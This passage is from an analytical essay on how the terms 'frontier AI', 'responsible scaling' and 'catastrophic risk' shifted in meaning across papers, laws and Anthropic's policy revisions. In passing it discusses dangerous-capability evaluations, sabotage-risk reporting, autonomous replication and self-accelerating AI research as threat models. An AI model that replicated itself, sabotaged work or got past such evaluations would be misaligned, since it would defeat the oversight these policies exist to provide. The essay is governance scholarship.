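Some critics want to drop the phrase altogether, including Helfrich (2024) in *The harms of terminology: why we should reject so-called "frontier AI"*.

The security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders object to the metaphor in *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024). They argue that the idea of a frontier gave Americans a "permission structure" for taking what they wanted. In the California gold rush, miners trespassed on public land and were allowed to stake private claims to the minerals they found there. Schneier and Sanders say AI companies treat other people's writing and pictures as the miners treated land and water, and hope the law won't catch up. They also cite the Kenyan workers whom OpenAI paid little more than a dollar an hour to sort through violent and abusive text, and argue that talk of an arms race with China excuses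 rule-breaking at home.

Much of this is a good case against the conduct but a weaker one against the word "frontier". Uber, one of the essay's examples, did not need the metaphor to get around local taxi laws. Nerlich's findings also fit the argument poorly, since a Chinese science minister talking about frontier research was probably not thinking of the conquest of the American West. The metaphor may still have an effect in Washington, where politicians have used "frontier" for decades because of what it reminds Americans of.

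A second complaint is that the term draws attention to harms that haven't happened and away from those that have. Ravindran and colleagues list this under the heading "hype", as one of the current readings of "frontier AI". At the time of the summit, Stilgoe called the risks on the agenda "mostly imaginary", and the roboticist Noel Sharkey pointed to inaccurate and prejudiced systems already used in policing, job interviews and airport surveillance.

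Anderljung and colleagues had tried to head this off by writing that society should urgently address the risks of current systems, and that rules for frontier AI should be only one part of a wider policy. The philosopher Seth Lazar gives a more general reply in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, arguing that it is reasonable to think ahead about frontier systems if one is humble and considers only futures that can be understood reasonably well from present knowledge of AI and society. Some harms that were hypothetical in 2023 are now real. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) finds that criminal misuse, damage to the information people rely on, and risks to critical systems have already caused considerable harm, though it still regards the conditions for a catastrophe as poorly understood. None of this settles whether ministers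 who spent two days on frontier AI would otherwise have spent them on biased policing software.

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology accepts that these models are dangerous but thinks the definition gives the wrong reason. In AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he argues that software becomes unsafe when it grows too complex for anyone to understand what it should and should not do, a problem engineers call the curse of flexibility. In his view, harm arises where people use the software, not from a "capability" inside the model, so a "safe frontier model" is an oxymoron and certifying one achieves nothing. Dobbe also expects companies to cheat, and cites the Peanut Corporation of America, whose chief executive had staff retest contaminated peanuts until a test came back negative.

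Dobbe's argument is persuasive for a hospital chatbot, where nearly everything depends on how the staff use it. It fits less well when a model can give a stranger workable instructions for a weapon, and for that kind of harm it makes sense to ask what the model can do. As Shevlane and colleagues write, a model with sufficiently dangerous abilities could pose risks even in settings that seem low-risk.

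### What the law counts as a frontier model

A developer needs to know whether a law applies before paying to train a model, and the phrase "highly capable" is too vague to settle that. Anderljung and colleagues admitted that their definition was too imprecise for regulation. In an appendix, they considered several ways to make it more precise but found none fully satisfying. The simplest was to set a threshold for the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, known as FLOP (floating-point operations). They gave 10^26 as an example, which they thought would cost about $100 million or more. They suggested that such a threshold could assure small companies and universities below it that they were exempt.

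President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, used the same figure that the July paper had given as an example. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes the order's two definitions of a "dual-use foundation model". The broad definition covered models with dangerous abilities, and its three examples closely matched three of the four in the July paper, leaving out disinformation. The interim definition, used to decide who had to report to the government, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The overlap in examples makes it likely that the July paper, or people close to it, influenced the order. The shared number is weaker evidence, because 10^26 was also a convenient round figure that no model on the market had yet reached. President Trump revoked the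 order in January 2025.

The definition in SB 1047, California's first attempt at a law, narrowed as the bill moved through the legislature. In May 2024 the bill covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model that could be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. The second clause was meant to cover efficient newcomers. After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators removed that clause and added a minimum training cost of $100 million, which excluded cheap models however capable they were. Governor Newsom still vetoed the bill.

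The laws that did pass are simpler. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* reports that California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and applies its strictest rules only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue. New York's RAISE Act at first had a $100 million cost floor and also covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language. Illinois and a draft federal bill use the same definition. The European Union's AI Act uses the category of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" and presumes that any such model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs to it. A developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

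In three American states, a frontier model is one that took a great deal of computing to train. In 2023 the phrase meant either a leading model or a dangerous one, and the amount of computing, though a different measure, was a reasonable stand-in for both. *Legal Considerations* calls computing power a proxy for capability, itself a proxy for risk, and warns that definitions layered this way tend to drift from their purpose. But anyone can apply a definition based on computing power, and a developer can do so in advance.

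Maldonado finds no strong technical basis for the thresholds. Grok 3 became the first model to cross 10^26 in February 2025, and the research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above the line by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training, and newer reasoning models do much of their computing when they answer a question, which a training threshold doesn't count. Maldonado wants the federal government to develop a capability-based definition and keep updating it, so that the law covers the models at "today's technological frontier and tomorrow's greatest risks".

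The leading models and the dangerous ones may not be the same, and which way the threshold should move depends on which kind it is meant to cover. If it is meant to cover leading models, 200 is far too many, and the threshold has to rise every year or two. But 200 may be right if it is meant to cover dangerous models, because the hundredth company's model that can help make a pathogen is no safer than the first. In that case the threshold should probably fall. Anderljung and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a threshold could fall over time by a formula, since better algorithms get more ability out of the same computing. A legislator who hears that the threshold is out of date should ask whether the speaker is concerned with leading models or dangerous ones.

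### Three models, eight definitions

Here are three imaginary models. A large company trains the first with 3 × 10^26 operations, and it is the most capable general model in the world. A small firm distils the second with 2 × 10^25 operations, and it matches the first on every test. A laboratory trains the third on genetic sequences with 5 × 10^23 operations. It can't write a letter, but it is better than any other model at suggesting changes that would make a virus spread faster.

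| Definition | Leading model | Cheaper equal | Small biology model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues, May 2023 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | Yes, if it could be dangerous | Yes, if it could be dangerous | No, too narrow |
| Frontier Model Forum, July 2023 | Yes, when new | No, it equals the best but does not exceed it | No |
| Executive Order 14110, interim test (revoked) | Yes | No | Yes |
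| Seoul pledges, May 2024 | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act ("systemic risk") | Yes | Yes, by presumption | No, not general-purpose |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Yes | No | No |
| World Internet Conference, November 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, as the leader in a specialised field |

Every definition covers the leading model, which journalists and governments would be watching anyway. The American statutes don't cover the cheaper model, although by assumption it can do everything the leading model can. New York's original text might have covered it. Even if the small firm's training run were large enough to meet the threshold, the firm would not face California's strictest rules until its revenue reached $500 million.

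The biology model may well be the most dangerous of the three, yet the July 2023 definition leaves it out, even though that definition is based on danger. Anderljung and colleagues excluded such models deliberately, reasoning that someone who builds a narrow tool for making pathogens worse intends or at least foresees the harm, that existing laws should already cover it, and that where they don't, changing them is urgent. This is a sensible division of labour between laws, but it means that "frontier AI" has never been a synonym for dangerous AI, even among the people who defined it by danger.

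The broadest definition in the table is also the most recent. It comes from a World Internet Conference report co-led by Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had asked in 2023 where the term came from, and Zeng Yi of Renmin University in Beijing. Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent were among the contributors. The report defines frontier AI by capability, in general or specialised domains, includes agents and robots built on such models, and sets no threshold for computing. No court could enforce this definition as it stands, but it does at least cover the virus.

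### The four questions

Nobody in particular introduced the phrase "frontier AI." Company staff and movement researchers defined it together in the two 2023 papers, and both groups lent it their credibility.

In 2018, using the term "frontier AI" committed a speaker to nothing. The July 2023 paper tied the term to proposed standards, including risk assessment before release and scrutiny by outside experts. A company that called its model frontier AI in that sense and then released it untested would have visibly failed to meet them. The Forum also asked for a commitment to safety, but a company could use the Forum's definition without accepting that its own models were dangerous.

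In a product announcement, the term "frontier AI" now commits a company to very little beyond the claim that it is among the leaders. In California, New York and Illinois, a developer above the threshold has legal duties whether or not it uses the term. The 2023 papers could not impose duties on anyone.

*Can critics still use it to object?* They can say that a company has broken a frontier AI law, or that the law draws its line in the wrong place, as Maldonado does. They can also still quote the danger definition back at the companies, as Dobbe did in 2023. But simply saying that a company builds frontier AI no longer works as an accusation, because companies say the same about themselves on their careers pages.

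## "Responsible scaling": the name and the promise behind it

When the term "responsible scaling" appeared in 2023, it came with a promise to stop under certain conditions, whereas a company can call its model "frontier AI" without promising anything. "Scaling" is the industry's word for making AI more capable, mostly by training larger models on more data with more computing power. Companies' first safety frameworks were responsible scaling policies, or RSPs.

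### What METR proposed in 2023

The fullest early account of the idea is METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, dated 26 September 2023. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, was then called ARC Evals. Anthropic's responsible scaling policy had taken effect a week earlier. Politicians already knew the phrase, and METR pointed to a press release from a California state senator and a speech by Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary. METR credited much of the intellectual content to Paul Christiano, who had founded its parent organisation, and thanked Holden Karnofsky for help with "framing and language".

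In METR's definition, an RSP specifies what level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to go on deploying or scaling until those protections improve. A good one would cover five things:

1. Limits: which observations would show that further scaling is, or may well be, unsafe.
2. Protections: which safeguards the developer needs in order to contain catastrophic risks.
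3. Evaluation: how the developer will catch early warning signs in time.
4. Response: whether the developer is prepared to pause if a model passes the limits and the protections can't catch up quickly.
5. Accountability: how outsiders can check all this, and how the developer will avoid rushed or hidden changes to the policy.

METR thought that if a model could walk an amateur through making a bioweapon, its developer would need two protections. The model would have to refuse to help, very reliably, whoever was asking, and its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would have to be safe from theft. Without reliable refusals, the developer would have to keep the model out of use, even by its own staff. If it couldn't prevent theft, it would have to lock the weights away as best it could and train no more models with that ability until its security improved. For some abilities,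 METR doubted that any existing protection would be enough. If AI could cause human extinction, or automate AI research and so hasten that danger, an RSP might commit the developer to an indefinite pause.

METR wanted RSPs to suit both people who think AI could be extremely dangerous and want a moratorium and people who think it is too early to worry. If developers tie further scaling to test results, development stops only where dangerous abilities appear. Benford and Snow described movements that agree on a problem but divide over the remedy, whereas METR was offering a single remedy to people who disagreed about the problem. METR acknowledged that this remedy would work only as well as the tests, and the science behind the tests was very new.

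METR expected voluntary commitments to fall short, and wrote that it did not intend RSPs as a substitute for regulation, "now or in the future". It edited that paragraph a month after publication. Readers had worried that people would think METR was recommending RSPs instead of regulation, or instead of an immediate worldwide pause if the world could reliably achieve one.

METR also suggested an exception that became important later. If careful developers stop and careless ones continue, stopping might make things worse. A policy could therefore let a developer continue if it judged the risk from its rivals unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways of preventing that risk, including intensive campaigning for regulation. The developer would then have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was using the exception and that its scaling was "no longer safe".

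### Anthropic's first policy

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, modeled on the biosafety levels that set a laboratory's precautions for handling a given germ. ASL-1 was for systems with no real potential for catastrophe, such as a chess program, and ASL-2 was for the chatbots of 2023. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that could act on their own to a small degree. Each level had its own safeguards against misuse and against theft of the weights. Anthropic would pause if a model was about to reach a level before that level's safeguards were ready.

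Looking back on the policy, Anthropic (2026) called these "if-then" commitments. It said it had deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill in the details once it knew more about what such models would be like.

The exception for rivals was very narrow and would not have covered one that was merely less careful. Williams and Freund quote the wording in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). It allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if "a clearly bad actor" was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

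### The quarrel over the name

Many people in the AI safety movement liked the contents of RSPs better than the name. *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (2023) is a long written dialogue in which Oliver Habryka and Ryan Greenblatt debate the issue. Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said he was "a bit paranoid" about terms changing meaning because he had watched it happen to "alignment". He quoted James Payor, who liked the policies' content but thought their name carried assumptions that were "seemingly deliberately there to make it harder to coordinate an AI stop". Akash Wasil and Siméon Campos also objected to the name, and Campos called the policies risk management done wrong.

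One assumption behind responsible scaling policies is that a company can scale responsibly at all. As Habryka put it, there would otherwise be nothing for the policy to govern. Scaling responsibly depends largely on being able to tell a dangerous model from a safe one. Greenblatt, a safety researcher, thought evaluators could probably tell when continued scaling was about to push the chance of disaster above 1%. Habryka thought this might work for a model picked at random, but not for one whose maker had every incentive to get it past the test.

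The evidence since then favours the doubters, though for a more mundane reason than Habryka gave. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished.

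The name also makes scaling the default. In METR's scheme, a developer continues until a test gives it a reason to stop, so the burden is to prove danger rather than safety. Someone who thinks the next model could kill everyone will want the reverse. Anthropic moved in that direction for a while. From October 2024, its policy required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the dangerous thresholds.

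Another criticism is that the name rules out stopping. METR's text does not, since METR explicitly discussed an indefinite pause. But few people read the text, and Habryka was probably right to expect that most would come away with something like "these people say they are being responsible". Payor also complained that the name presented the policy's basic categories as closed to revision. That complaint looks weak now, because Anthropic has published nine versions in under three years and has revised nearly everything.

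Habryka's alternative was "conditional pause commitments". Companies would simply say under what conditions they would stop and under what conditions they would start again, and critics could argue about those. Greenblatt agreed that this was a better term and thought it was basically what RSPs were trying to be. He had one reservation, which is that the right moment to pause depends on what safeguards a company has, and the new name left safeguards out. (He tried adding "including countermeasures" and decided that the result was terrible.)

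Greenblatt and Habryka disagreed about how much the name mattered. Greenblatt granted that "responsible scaling policy" suggested things that weren't true, but he cared more that companies would have a written policy. Outsiders could then argue that it was insufficient, and employees could point to it when they objected. Habryka worried more about losing the ability to object. He said that most people working on AI safety were already employees of AI companies, and he expected that within a few years his withdrawing an endorsement would carry little weight. He thought that if he waited to object until a policy was clearly not serious, too many careers would by then depend on getting along with the companies. Habryka was describing the same process as Selznick and his successors, and he thought it was happening to him.

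Three of the best-known defenders of RSPs had ties to METR or Anthropic. Christiano argued in October 2023 that good RSPs would reduce risk and make effective regulation easier, but granted that a well-enforced global pause would reduce risk further. Greenblatt understood him to expect roughly a tenfold reduction in risk, and thought fivefold more realistic. Karnofsky wrote that the world was not ready for the AI it might soon get. He would have paused everywhere if the choice were his, but since it wasn't, he backed RSPs as something people with different views could support. He disclosed that his wife, Daniela Amodei, was Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in the company. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, called RSPs "pauses done right". He argued that people who demand a pause seldom say what would end it, whereas an RSP states in advance when to stop and when to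 resume.

All three had reasons beyond their jobs, and Christiano in particular conceded a good deal. But Hubinger's defence works only if the policy includes a pause.

### The names other companies chose

Williams and Freund count 11 companies that adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, but the name spread less widely than the idea. OpenAI first spoke of a "risk-informed development policy", then published a Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Neither title contains "responsible" or "scaling". The titles refer to preparation and safety, but not to when a company would stop scaling.

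The documents did contain stopping rules. OpenAI's first framework barred the company from releasing a model it rated above "medium" risk after safeguards, and from further developing one it rated "critical". In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's first version was looser. If a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or take other steps such as running more precise tests.

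### How Anthropic's text changed before 2026

Anthropic (2026) keeps a dated list of versions and a frank account of how it fell short in the first year. One round of tests ran three days past the three-month deadline. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one area weren't designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility. Version 2.0, in October 2024, extended the testing interval to six months and dropped the numerical margin. The lapses were small, but precise commitments are useful because anyone can check whether they were met, even when a test is only three days late.

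Version 2.0 also strengthened some parts of the policy and weakened others. Anthropic added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and tightened its internal governance. But autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and gather resources in the wild, would now trigger further testing rather than stronger safeguards, though it had been one of METR's two main examples of a danger. The exception for rivals also grew. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic could now lower its safeguards even outside an emergency if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without "equivalent" protections.

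The undefined levels were a more serious matter. In 2023 Habryka and Greenblatt had called Anthropic's policy an IOU on the most important questions. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 60% chance that Anthropic would work out tests and some specific safeguards for ASL-4 within two years, provided no model reached ASL-3 first. Habryka roughly agreed, and said he disliked the other 40%, in which the policy would lead people to stop pressing Anthropic and then never materialise.

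In March 2025, with version 2.1, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each level before building models of the level below, saying that capabilities don't arrive in such neat groups. In May 2025 it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders, and activated ASL-3 safeguards the same month. When it rewrote the policy in 2026, Anthropic described the higher levels as "largely undefined". It had changed its promise to define them instead of keeping it. Anthropic did put the ASL-3 safeguards in place, however. To meet that standard, it built classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons.

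### Version 3

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, led its development. The main change is a table with two sets of safeguards for each dangerous capability. Anthropic plans to implement the first set whatever its competitors do. It recommends the second, more demanding set for the whole industry, but says it "cannot commit to following" those safeguards on its own.

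Anthropic must now delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could dramatically speed up AI research. The first is when Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, and Anthropic can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic's precautions are weaker than theirs.

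Nothing in the policy requires Anthropic to pause if it is level with a careless rival. That situation prompted the rewrite, although Anthropic writes in the introduction that it has not yet arisen but "looks likely enough that we want to prepare for it". The provisions on pausing also do not apply to a model that is dangerous only because it can help make a biological weapon. For such a model, Anthropic promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections or better.

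Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the latest, took effect on 8 July.

| | Versions 1 and 2 | Version 3.0 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must pause or delay | When it lacks the safeguards for a model's capability level | When it has a clear lead, or when all close rivals are safer | The same; elsewhere it "would strongly consider pausing" |
| What a careless rival changes | Anthropic may lower its safeguards (in version 1, only in an extreme emergency) | Anthropic need not delay | The same |
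| Security against theft by states | A commitment for a later level | A recommendation to the industry | The same |
| Plans for better safeguards | Requirements for each level, undefined from ASL-4 up | Public goals in a roadmap | The same |
| Published account of risk | Reports on capabilities and safeguards (from version 2) | A risk report every three to six months | The same, with every redaction disclosed |
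| Outside review | Expert input (from version 2) | Compulsory for a highly capable model if the public report is heavily redacted | Also whenever the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it |
| Staff who see the full risk report | No such report | All with regular clearance | At least 200 |

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust to hold the company to its mission. Since April 2026, the Trust has also had to approve the choice of outside reviewers. Its power to restrain the company is doubtful. Habryka complained in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could override it. Mowshowitz (2026) closely reads the company's prospectus for selling shares to the public in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and concludes that the founders and employees together still can.

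The sentence about considering a pause dates from April 2026, when readers found version 3.0 unclear. Anthropic explained that it had always been free to pause whenever it saw fit. That is true of every company, and the old policy was interesting because it took away some of that discretion.

A "public goal" is a new kind of promise. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people who find such weaknesses. It gave a target date of 1 January 2027 and claimed "moderate confidence". According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it built an automated system, compared the results with those of bounties that ran from April to September, and declared the goal complete on 6 October. This goal is much more specific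 than anything in the old policy about ASL-4, but Anthropic both chose it and judged whether it had met it. Another early goal required Anthropic only to "launch" some ambitious security projects, which it did within weeks.

### Anthropic's reasons, and how good they are

Anthropic justified the rewrite by reviewing what it had hoped the policy would achieve. It had wanted a rule that would force its own staff to take safeguards seriously, and it thinks this worked. It had wanted other companies to copy the policy, and they did. It had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would convince governments and competitors of the danger, and that the world would be ready to help by the time the safeguards became too hard for one company. Neither happened. The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous, and American politics moved towards competitiveness and growth.

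Meanwhile, the next safeguards looked impossible for Anthropic to build alone. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic writes that it could have defined ASL-4 loosely enough to guarantee compliance, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. This is the company's assessment of its own work, though it is critical in places.

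Williams and Freund report another reason, which is that a company has an incentive not to notice it has crossed a threshold when crossing triggers very expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic faced this pressure just before the rewrite. On 10 February 2026, it announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, though confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 abolished that threshold and kept only a higher one. Anthropic gained less from this change than the timing suggests, even if it looks as though the company dropped the threshold because it was about to cross it, since it also published a report on the model's sabotage risk, which is close to what crossing would have required.

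The case for version 3.0 rests mainly on a collective action argument. In it, Anthropic writes that its previous policy committed it to keep risk acceptable "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That isn't quite right, because version 2 had an exception that let Anthropic carry on if a competitor was careless. Williams and Freund point out that the rewrite changed the starting point. Anthropic previously needed a reason to weaken strong safeguards, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and needs a reason, such as a clear lead, to strengthen them.

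Some people felt deceived, since Anthropic had let them believe that the old commitment was binding. Karnofsky describes the change as a move away from "implied" commitments to pause, but it would be fairer to say that the commitment was explicit and that the footnote weakening it was easy to miss. Anthropic used to describe its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which meant pausing if it lacked them. The changelog in version 3.0 still describes the 2024 text in much the same way.

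Williams and Freund disliked the update at first but later changed their minds. They think Anthropic could have kept the commitment and actually paused, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. Pausing would have meant falling behind, and using the exception would have tempted the company to argue that each new model added little danger. They prefer the third option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise nobody will keep. But they worry that other companies will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding the transparency, and that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework".

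Their argument is good if, as they assumed, Anthropic was never likely to pause. But a promise can do some good even when the company will probably break it, because the public notices and the company is embarrassed. Williams and Freund acknowledge that deploying a model without the promised safeguards would have drawn scrutiny, whereas a risk report in which the company finds the danger too high and then justifies going ahead will get less attention. The claim that a company can't hold back alone also looks weaker since November 2026, when Anthropic delayed training its next model and, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, stopped the general release of new advanced ones. Both steps may prove short, and neither shows that Anthropic could sustain a year-long stop.

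### When Anthropic met its own threshold

The threshold for automated AI research determines whether a model counts as highly capable, so the two situations that require a delay depend on it. Under version 3.4, a model meets the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the speed of AI progress that is probably due to automation and seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

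Doubling the speed means making two years of progress in one. Anthropic's example assumes that in a normal year computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, a combined factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the speed requires an 81-fold gain in one year. This is a much higher bar than doubling what each researcher gets done. The July revision also excluded cases where AI does a great deal of the research but progress is slowing for other reasons, so the overall pace stays level. Anthropic doesn't consider the threshold met in such cases because the trend might continue rather than accelerate.

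Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which covered models as of mid-July, was the first company document to test this definition. Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, now acting as outside reviewer, saw an unredacted version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that, by METR's calculation, Anthropic's private figures implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards "not crossed".

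On 10 November 2026 Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Zinner found this in an amendment to the company's prospectus and could find no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. The forecasts behind the decision aren't public. METR had seen much of the underlying evidence, but disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

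Under the old policy, a comparable finding would have required Anthropic to have the next level of safeguards in place or pause, unless it invoked the exception for rivals. Under version 3, it leads to security research, closer monitoring of the company's own AI development, alignment assessments and more reporting. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

### Would version 3 satisfy METR's 2023 exception?

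METR had made an exception for a developer that kept scaling because of its rivals, provided it met certain conditions. Version 3 makes something like that exception the norm, so it matters how many of the conditions it keeps.

If Anthropic judges the risk from the industry's models to be high, and goes ahead partly because other developers would anyway, its risk report must explain how its models and precautions compare with theirs. In its policy, Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is small. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, which normally needs approval only from the chief executive and one other officer. Employees see at least a lightly redacted version. Publishing the report goes further than METR's request for openness with staff, the board and state authorities.

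The condition that a developer must first exhaust its other options was dropped. Anthropic only has to describe the steps it took to raise awareness and encourage regulation. Williams and Freund think it has campaigned less than its own reasoning requires, since a company that believes only collective action will work should be pushing very hard for it. When a bill that Anthropic had drafted leaked in the autumn of 2026, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. This is one critic's view, and Anthropic has since proposed further legislation, including limits on how fast AI can improve itself.

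The admission METR wanted from a developer, that its scaling was no longer safe, is also gone. Under version 3, Anthropic instead has to explain why a model's benefits justify its risks. A company can present that explanation as good news, which it could not easily do with an admission that its scaling was unsafe.

Anthropic hasn't yet had to make the statement in either form, since the August report found the risk low and METR agreed. Its recent language hints at how it might. Mowshowitz found that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger, while presenting AI that speeds up AI research as the core of the business plan. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, is more candid about the danger, calling this the "most treacherous stretch of the journey". He considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable" and believes that companies can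 build AI safely, but adds in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This conditional commitment to pause is broader than anything in version 3, but it appears in an essay and includes no test for when it would apply.

### The four questions

METR and Anthropic introduced "responsible scaling" within a week of each other, after consulting on it. Karnofsky contributed to both METR's text and the later rewrite of Anthropic's. Anthropic didn't take the phrase from the AI safety movement, but it did benefit from METR's credibility as an independent evaluator. METR has stayed independent enough to contradict the company in public.

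At first, "responsible scaling" meant a developer's commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Anthropic's commitment had a narrow exception and left large parts undefined, but it was definite enough that the company could visibly fail to meet it, as it did when it ran three days late.

Anthropic's responsible scaling policy now commits the company to much more reporting than in 2023, some outside review, ASL-3 safeguards and a list of goals. It requires a delay only if Anthropic is well ahead or if its rivals are safer. The movement has gained transparency but lost most of its commitment to stopping, which was the part METR had offered to people who wanted a moratorium.

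Critics can still use the old meaning. Williams and Freund quote the former commitment word for word, and METR holds Anthropic to its own threshold. But the name doesn't help them, because Anthropic removed the pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy without having to change the title. If the document had been called *Conditional Pause Commitments*, as Habryka wanted, Anthropic could hardly have avoided renaming it.

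## "Catastrophic risk": from human extinction to a legal threshold

A policy that promises safeguards against disaster has to define disaster. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Four months later, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy addressed "catastrophic risks". In September 2025, California put that phrase into a statute, with a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

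### Extinction and catastrophe

A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm. The harm need not be as severe as in an existential risk, which threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed 100 million people would be a catastrophe, but the survivors could rebuild. Many people in the AI safety movement give extinction special weight because it would also prevent all later generations from existing.

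Some existential risks might not look like catastrophes. For example, governments and companies could hand one decision after another to AI systems, each time for a sensible reason, until people can no longer take the decisions back. Humanity may then have lost control of its future without any single deadly event. A definition of catastrophic risk based on deaths and financial damage would not cover this.

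Anthropic's early wording would probably have missed it too. In 2023 the company described catastrophic risks as those where a model "directly causes large scale devastation". While OpenAI was still drafting its first Preparedness Framework, the company's Aleksander Madry listed "four priority catastrophic risk areas" in a statement to the US Senate. They were individualised persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats.

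The word changed partly because the kind of document did. The May 2023 statement was a single sentence meant to get attention, whereas testing teams use a safety framework to decide what to look for. They can't test for extinction, so the framework has to describe risks they can test for, such as a model helping a novice make a pathogen.

### What three companies mean by it

By April 2025 OpenAI's main term was "severe harm", which its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a danger most closely only if it meets five criteria. There has to be a plausible path from the AI to the harm, and a way to measure the abilities involved. The harm also has to be severe, out of reach without frontier AI (at that scale or cost, for example), and either immediate or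 beyond repair.

Anthropic, which helped make "catastrophic" the usual word, has moved in the opposite direction by bringing extinction back into its definition. In a footnote to version 3.0 of its policy, the company says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". As an indication of scale, one of the policy's thresholds concerned weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19, which killed millions.

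Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) refers to "severe" harm and, for a new set of lower warning levels, "significant" harm. A GovAI commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticizes Google for not explaining how the two differ in practice. The two levels for CBRN weapons are otherwise almost identical, so a tester would have to guess how many deaths make an attack severe.

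These differences affect what a company means when it reports that catastrophic risk from a model is low. If the model might well help somebody kill 500 people, the report could be true under Anthropic's definition but would be false under California's.

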